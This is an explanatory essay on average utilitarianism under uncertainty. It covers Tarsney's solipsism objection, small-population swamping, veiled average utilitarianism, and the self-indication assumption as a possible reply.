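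This brings solipsism back. Let K be a billion, and suppose a world with 10¹⁸ subjects has an average welfare of 1. An extra unit of welfare adds about 10⁻²⁷ to that world's value. If Ava is alone and her lifetime welfare is far below a billion, an extra unit adds about 10⁻⁹, which is 10¹⁸ times as much. She should be just as selfish as under AU. With larger populations the problem is worse than under AU, because the effect of a unit shrinks with the square of total welfare.

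A unit of welfare would still matter a good deal in a large world if happiness and suffering nearly cancelled out, leaving the total near zero. With 10¹⁸ subjects and K at a billion, however, average welfare would have to differ from zero by no more than about a billionth of a unit, which would be a remarkable coincidence. We could also raise K to 10¹⁸, so that the limits don't matter much in a world of the size we expect. But that looks like choosing a theory of value to get the advice we wanted, and it stops working if the world is far larger. With 10²⁵ subjects at an average of 1, Ava would again give herself about 100,000 times as much weight as anyone else.

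### Small populations in general

Solipsism is the most extreme example of a wider problem, small-population swamping, in which hypotheses with few welfare subjects dominate choice even when they are improbable. Tarsney describes an average utilitarian who is 99% confident that the universe will eventually contain 10⁵⁰ welfare subjects, because advanced civilizations will flourish, and 1% confident that it will only ever contain 10²⁰. A given benefit raises the average 10³⁰ times as much in the smaller universe. Weighted by her credences, it still counts for about 10²⁸ times as much there, so she should act almost entirely as though the future will be small.

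She would similarly neglect the possibility that insects or relatively simple artificial intelligences are sentient, or that the universe is vast and full of life. Suppose she is 99% confident that insects are welfare subjects, and that counting them would make the population a thousand times larger. She can give one unit to a human or one unit to each of ten insects. If insects count, helping them does ten times as much good. But her 1% credence in the smaller population makes helping the human slightly better in expectation, so she should do that. A total utilitarian with the same credences would help the insects even if there were only two of them.

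Ignoring extremely small probabilities doesn't avoid the problem, because 1% is not extremely small. The problem also arises without an outlandish hypothesis like solipsism, since reasonable people disagree about insect sentience and the length of the future.

Tarsney adds two caveats to the example about the future. If the future is large, people alive now may be able to affect far more lives, and so might change average welfare by about as much as they could if it were small. An act that makes every future life one unit better raises the average by nearly one unit whether there are 10²⁰ future people or 10⁵⁰. We may also be able to influence how many people there will be, in which case we can't treat population size as fixed. These caveats matter most for decisions about the long-term future and make little difference to a choice like Ava's, where the size of the benefit is fixed.

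### When the large population is certain

Large populations can make average utilitarianism look selfish or shortsighted, but Tarsney and Thomas show that they can also make it agree with critical-level utilitarianism, a much more conventional theory. Critical-level utilitarianism subtracts a fixed amount c, the critical level, from each subject's welfare and adds up the results. Adding someone makes the world better only if their welfare is above c. If c is zero, the theory is total utilitarianism.

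Suppose there are Z subjects whom our choice does not affect, with an average welfare of c. We can add a group of n subjects whose total welfare is W. The average for everyone is then

(cZ + W)/(Z + n) = c + (W − cn)/(Z + n)

The quantity W − cn is the group's value according to critical-level utilitarianism. If Z is much larger than any group we could add, Z + n is nearly the same for every option, so the option with the largest W − cn also has the highest average. Tarsney and Thomas prove that whenever critical-level utilitarianism ranks one option above another, AU ranks them the same way once Z is large enough. They prove the same for variable value views. Asheim and Zuber's rank discounting instead converges on a theory that gives absolute priority to the worse off.

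Their paper includes an example with ten billion existing people, all at welfare 1. We could either raise them all to 2 or create a number of new people at 1.5. If nobody else has ever lived, AU ranks the first option higher, however many new people we could create. Suppose instead that we could create a trillion, and that there is an unaffected population with an average welfare of zero. Once that population exceeds about 3.4 billion, AU ranks creating the new people higher, as total utilitarianism does.

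The unaffected population in the real world is probably much larger than that. Tarsney and Thomas count at least 6.6 × 10¹⁷ past mammals, or 5 × 10²⁰ past vertebrates. Their count is lower than the one in Ava's case because they assume an average lifespan of ten years. Most of these animals lived short lives, so their average welfare may well be close to zero. AU would then rank many options much as total utilitarianism does, including options that affect human extinction. In one of their examples, ten billion people now have an average welfare of 1, and a future population of 10¹⁷ with an average of 2 will exist only if we avoid catastrophe. With an unaffected population of 10²⁰ at zero, AU implies that reducing the risk of catastrophe by one in a billion would be worth giving up about 2% of everyone's present welfare. Without the unaffected population, it would be worth giving up about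 two billionths of a unit each.

AU can come very close to total utilitarianism and still imply that Ava should be selfish, because she is uncertain about Z. Tarsney and Thomas hold the unaffected population fixed, so dividing by it doesn't change the ranking of options. When Z is uncertain, AU in effect multiplies Ava's credence in each state by 1/Z, or by 1 if she is alone. This turns her odds of a billion to one against solipsism into odds of a billion to one in favor of it, so she behaves like a total utilitarian who is almost certain that nobody else exists.

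Tarsney and Thomas extend their result to gambles, but only if the unaffected population is certain to be large enough. Any credence in solipsism violates that condition. They leave uncertainty about the unaffected population to future research.

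## Can average utilitarians escape by treating uncertainty differently?

Ava's selfishness depends on AU, her credence in solipsism, and her rule for choosing under uncertainty. An average utilitarian could therefore keep AU as her ranking of worlds and revise one of the other two.

### Ignoring tiny probabilities

The simplest revision is to ignore any possibility whose probability is below some threshold. If Ava's threshold is one in a million and she gives solipsism a probability of one in a billion, she can ignore it and help the others. *Average Utilitarianism Implies Solipsistic Egoism* traces the idea to Buffon in 1777 but notes that philosophers generally consider it unsatisfactory.

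One difficulty with ignoring very unlikely possibilities is that a possibility's probability depends on how finely we describe it. In a fair lottery with ten million tickets, each ticket has less than a one-in-a-million chance of winning, so someone who ignored every chance that small would have to ignore the whole draw. Small risks also add up. If a pollutant gives each of ten billion people a one-in-ten-million chance of dying, it will kill about a thousand of them, but someone who considered each death separately would ignore them all. Someone who followed this rule would also have no reason to take even a free precaution against a disaster whose probability is below the threshold.

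The threshold would also have to be above Ava's credence in solipsism, which is 1% at the top of Tarsney's range. With a threshold that high, she would have to ignore a one-in-200 chance of dying in an operation.

Even if Ava could safely ignore solipsism, she would still face small-population swamping, because no sensible probability threshold excludes the more ordinary hypotheses that cause it. Suppose she is 80% confident that all 5 × 10²² vertebrates are welfare subjects and 20% confident that only the 10¹⁸ mammals are. She should then give a mammal's interests about 12,500 times as much weight as a fish's, even though she thinks fish are probably welfare subjects.

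### Dividing expected welfare by expected population

Thomas (2016), in *Topics in Population Ethics*, describes a different rule, veiled average utilitarianism (VAU). Instead of finding the average in each state and then taking the expectation, it uses two expectations:

value of an option = expected total welfare / expected population size

Ava's expected population is about 10¹⁸, because solipsism contributes almost nothing to it.

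| Option | Expected gain in total welfare | Expected population | Gain in value under VAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help others | about 10⁶ | about 10¹⁸ | about 10⁻¹² |
| Help herself | 1 | about 10¹⁸ | about 10⁻¹⁸ |

Helping others is now better by a factor of a million. Neither option changes who exists, so both have the same denominator and VAU ranks them as total utilitarianism does.

The rule comes from a version of the veil of ignorance in which the chooser knows that she exists but not which state of the world is actual. She is more likely to find herself in a state with many people than in an equally probable state with few, since there are more people she could be. Her expected welfare is the expected total welfare divided by the expected population.

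Thomas prefers VAU to expected average welfare mainly because of a pair of lotteries, L100 and M100. A fair coin determines whether 99 people named Bob exist or only Ann does.

| Lottery | Heads | Tails | Expected average | VAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L100 | 99 Bobs at 10 | Ann alone at −20 | −5 | 9.7 |
| M100 | 99 Bobs at −20 | Ann alone at 10 | −5 | −19.7 |

M100 is worse for every Bob and better only for Ann, yet the two lotteries have the same expected average. Thomas finds this extremely implausible. Under VAU, L100 has an expected total of (990 − 20)/2 = 485 and an expected population of 50, so its value is 485/50 = 9.7. The same calculation for M100 gives −985/50 = −19.7.

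Averaging each possible person's expected welfare, conditional on her existing, also ranks L100 higher, but it fails elsewhere. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes. In one lottery, Ann lives alone at 10 in 99 of them and Bob lives alone at −20 in the other. A second lottery swaps their welfare levels, so Ann lives at −20 and Bob at 10. This averaging gives both lotteries −5, although the first will almost certainly produce a happy life and the second a miserable one. VAU again gives 9.7 and −19.7.

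In a later talk, Thomas, in *The Multiverse and the Veil*, derives VAU from two principles:

- Person-based choice: if everyone who might exist in one choice situation faces the same prospects as everyone who might exist in another, we should treat the two situations alike. If Ann and Bob each have an even chance of 10 or −1, we should choose for them as we would for Kate, who faces that gamble alone.
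- Statewise impartiality: if two choice situations look the same in every state except for which people are involved, we should treat them alike.

If a theory satisfies both, its verdicts in cases without uncertainty determine all its other verdicts. To find its verdict on a gamble, we can imagine that every possible outcome happens, each in its own branch of a multiverse with its own people, and combine all these people into one population. L100 becomes a world with 99 people at 10 and one at −20, for an average of 9.7. More probable states get proportionally more branches, so Ava's choice becomes a choice about a world with roughly a billion copies of the realist population for every solitary Ava.

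Expected average welfare depends only on what happens within each state, so it satisfies statewise impartiality and must violate person-based choice. This result doesn't support averaging, which Thomas dislikes and uses only to illustrate the theorem. The theorem extends total utilitarianism to expected total welfare.

### When a better average loses

Tarsney objects that VAU violates statewise dominance, the principle that an option is better if its outcome is better in every possible state of the world. In his counterexample, two states are equally likely, and the choice affects how many people will exist in each.

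| Option | State 1 | State 2 | VAU |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 1 person at 10 | 9 people at 20 | 19 |
| L2 | 9 people at 11 | 1 person at 21 | 12 |

L2 has the higher average in both states, yet VAU ranks L1 higher. Both have an expected population of 5, but L1 puts most of its people in the state where life is good, while L2 puts most of its people in the state where life is only half as good. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. If the chooser learned which state was actual, she would pick L2 in either case.

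From behind the veil, L1 looks better because it offers a nine-in-ten chance of a life at 20. An average utilitarian who was persuaded by the veil argument has some reason to accept this. But if she holds AU because she thinks worlds with higher averages are better, VAU requires her to choose an option she knows will produce the worse world.

This conflict can't arise when the options don't change the population of any state, as in Ava's case. A higher average in every state then means a higher total in every state, and so a higher expected total. But a general decision rule also has to cover decisions about creating people.

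Thomas concedes that VAU's departure from expected utility theory counts strongly against it. He offers two points in its favour, though he says they have "more the character of consolation than of defence". First, people who think that existence can't be better or worse for someone than never existing may already need an unorthodox theory of what is good for an individual under risk, so they should be ready to accept an unorthodox theory of overall value. Second, the problems with expected average welfare are bad enough that someone sympathetic to AU may still prefer VAU.

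### Treating your own existence as evidence

The other main reply keeps expected average welfare but changes Ava's credence in solipsism. It uses the self-indication assumption (SIA), the principle that one's own existence is evidence for hypotheses on which more observers exist. *Saving Average Utilitarianism from Tarsney* illustrates this with a God who tosses a fair coin and creates one inhabited planet if it lands heads, or 99 equally populated ones if it lands tails. Under SIA, an inhabitant who knows only this should be 99% confident in tails, because 99 of the 100 planets they could be on exist only if the coin landed tails.

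If Ava's credence in solipsism is p before she takes her existence into account, and realism implies N subjects, SIA changes it to

p / (p + (1 − p)N)

With p at 10⁻⁹ and N at 10¹⁸, the result is about 10⁻²⁷, far below the 10⁻¹² at which selfishness becomes the better choice. The selfish option now adds about 10⁻¹⁸ to expected average welfare and the altruistic option about 10⁻¹².

This works for any N because AU makes a benefit to Ava count N times as much if she is alone, and SIA makes it N times less likely that she is. She should help others whenever she can give them more than 1/(1 − p) units for each unit she gives up. A total utilitarian with the original credence p would use the same condition. Learning that grass was sentient or that there were vast alien civilizations would not make her more selfish.

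Katja Grace had already drawn the conclusion about solipsism in *SIA on other minds*, without applying it to AU. In her example, you are initially undecided between a world with one mind among billions of zombies and a world with billions of conscious minds. Under SIA, your own consciousness makes the second world billions of times as probable as the first.

The main rival to SIA is the self-sampling assumption (SSA), the principle that one should reason as if drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. In the coin example, SSA leaves the probability of tails at 50%, since there would be an inhabitant to draw however the coin landed. On the forum post's reading, Tarsney implicitly assumes SSA, because he doesn't adjust the credence for the number of subjects.

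### Which observers count?

Ava knows more than that she exists; she also knows, for example, that she is a human and not a mouse. On a common formulation, SIA counts only observers with the same evidence as Ava. SSA favors hypotheses on which such observers make up a larger share of all observers. So what each principle implies about solipsism depends on how well solipsism predicts Ava's evidence.

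The table starts from a credence of 10⁻⁹ and assumes that 10¹¹ of the 10¹⁸ subjects under realism are human. The last row also assumes that a realist world would be certain to contain exactly one subject with all of Ava's evidence.

| If solipsism is true, the lone mind is | Credence in solipsism under SSA | Credence in solipsism under SIA |
|---|---|---|
| as likely to resemble Ava as a random subject is | 10⁻⁹ | 10⁻²⁷ |
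| certain to be human | about 1% | 10⁻²⁰ |
| certain to have exactly Ava's evidence | almost 100% | 10⁻⁹ |

In the second row, only one subject in ten million is human under realism, so under SSA, Ava's finding that she is human favors solipsism by a factor of ten million. Under SIA, the 10¹¹ humans count in favor of realism, but the other mammals don't. In the third row, each hypothesis contains one observer with Ava's evidence, so SIA has no effect. SSA leaves the probability of solipsism unchanged only in the first row, and it makes Ava selfish in all three. SIA makes her altruistic in the first two but not in the third.

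*Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) explains why SIA sometimes has no effect. If exactly one philosopher of a certain kind exists whether the universe is small or large, an observer is more likely to exist in the large universe but proportionally less likely to be that philosopher, so the two effects cancel.

Defenders of the SIA reply can answer that the third row starts from the wrong credence. A world with 10¹⁸ subjects has far more chances to contain someone with Ava's exact evidence than a world with one subject. If her credence of 10⁻⁹ doesn't reflect this, she should lower it, which would put her near the first row.

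So it matters whether Tarsney's figure already takes Ava's existence and experience into account. He doesn't discuss anthropic evidence, which supports the forum post's reading. But he argues from modesty that, given how little anyone knows about metaphysics, nobody should end up with a credence far below one in a billion. A commenter on the post similarly thought there should be a lower limit that doesn't depend on the number of possible individuals. To end up at 10⁻⁹ after applying the formula above with N at 10¹⁸, someone would have to start out almost certain of solipsism. Ava therefore can't treat 10⁻⁹ as a floor for her final credence and also use SIA to lower it to 10⁻²⁷.

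### How sure must Ava be of SIA?

The best-known objection to SIA is Nick Bostrom's presumptuous philosopher. Bostrom imagines that physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe to two. One implies a trillion trillion observers, and the other implies a trillion times as many. The evidence is otherwise balanced, and a simple experiment would show which theory is true. A philosopher who accepts SIA tells the physicists that they don't need to run it, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely. The reply to Tarsney relies on the same kind of reasoning, with a factor even larger than a trillion.

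In *Alternatives to the Self-Indication Assumption Are Doomed*, Adelstein (2024) argues that rejecting SIA is worse than accepting it. Suppose humanity will only ever have either 100 billion or 100 quadrillion members, and you are among the first 100 billion. Being this early is a million times more likely on the smaller hypothesis. Without SIA, you should therefore become very confident that humanity will end soon, which is the reasoning of the doomsday argument. With SIA, the larger hypothesis starts with a million-fold advantage, which exactly cancels the evidence from being early.

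Adelstein also uses Bostrom's case in which Adam and Eve, the only people so far, firmly intend to have a child unless a wounded deer limps past their cave. They know a child would lead to billions of descendants. If they reason without SIA, they should expect the deer to appear, since otherwise they would be improbably early among all humans. This is a serious point in SIA's favor.

Infinite populations are a harder problem for SIA. If Ava gives any credence to there being infinitely many subjects, SIA makes her certain of it. AU then offers no guidance, because no finite benefit can change the average. Armstrong notes that SIA breaks down even when only the expected number of observers is infinite. Suppose the chance of 2 observers is 1/2, the chance of 4 is 1/4, the chance of 8 is 1/8, and so on. Multiplying each probability by the number of observers gives 1 every time, and infinitely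 many equal weights can't be scaled to add up to 1.

VAU has trouble here too. Thomas considers infinitely many people at welfare level 10 and infinitely many at −1. We can group them so that there are a thousand people at 10 for each one at −1, or the reverse, so his method of pooling people doesn't yield a definite average.

Ava doesn't have to reject SIA to become selfish again. Suppose she has a credence r that SIA is mistaken, and would have a credence of 10⁻⁹ in solipsism if it were. Her overall credence in solipsism is then

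r × 10⁻⁹ + (1 − r) × 10⁻²⁷

The second term is negligible, so her credence passes the 10⁻¹² break-even point once r is more than about 0.1%. With the vertebrate estimate, r only has to exceed one in 50 million. It's hard to see how anyone could be more than 99.9% confident in a principle this controversial. A defender could deny that doubts about a rule of reasoning should be averaged like doubts about facts, but would then need another way to handle them.

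Armstrong avoids choosing between SIA and SSA by using only the probabilities that an outside observer would assign. This doesn't help average utilitarians. In one of his examples, an average utilitarian chooses between a coupon that pays £1 if humanity survives and one that pays £1 if an unrelated, equally likely event occurs. Suppose both chances are 50%, and there will be 1,000 people if humanity survives and ten if it doesn't. If each pound adds one unit of welfare, the survival coupon adds 0.0005 to expected average welfare. The other coupon adds about 0.025, because it may pay out when there are only ten people. Armstrong attributes the preference for the second coupon to average utilitarianism, not to any special fear of extinction.

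### How the two replies are related

Under some conditions, using SIA with expected average welfare gives the same results as VAU. Suppose that state s has credence pₛ, population Nₛ and total welfare Wₛ. If every subject counts as someone Ava might be, SIA changes her credence in that state to

pₛNₛ / (expected population)

The average welfare in the state is Wₛ/Nₛ. Multiplying this by the state's weight, pₛNₛ/(expected population), cancels Nₛ and leaves pₛWₛ/(expected population). Summing over all states gives expected total welfare divided by expected population, which is VAU.

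The equivalence fails when Ava knows that she isn't one of the additional subjects. If she is unsure whether insects are sentient, SIA doesn't raise her credence that they are, because the number of humans is the same either way. She would still neglect insects under expected average welfare, but not under VAU. Uncertainty about the future works the same way. SIA initially raises her credence in a future with 10⁵⁰ people relative to one with 10²⁰, but her knowledge that she lives early in history cancels that increase, as in the doomsday case. So the SIA reply may solve the solipsism problem but leave much of small-population swamping unsolved.

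The two approaches also differ when a choice affects how many people will exist. Suppose that the people in the table for Tarsney's counterexample have not been born yet, and that the chooser knows she isn't one of them. SIA leaves the two states equally likely, so the expected average is 15 for L1 and 16 for L2. If she uses SIA, she chooses L2, in line with statewise dominance, while a follower of VAU chooses L1.
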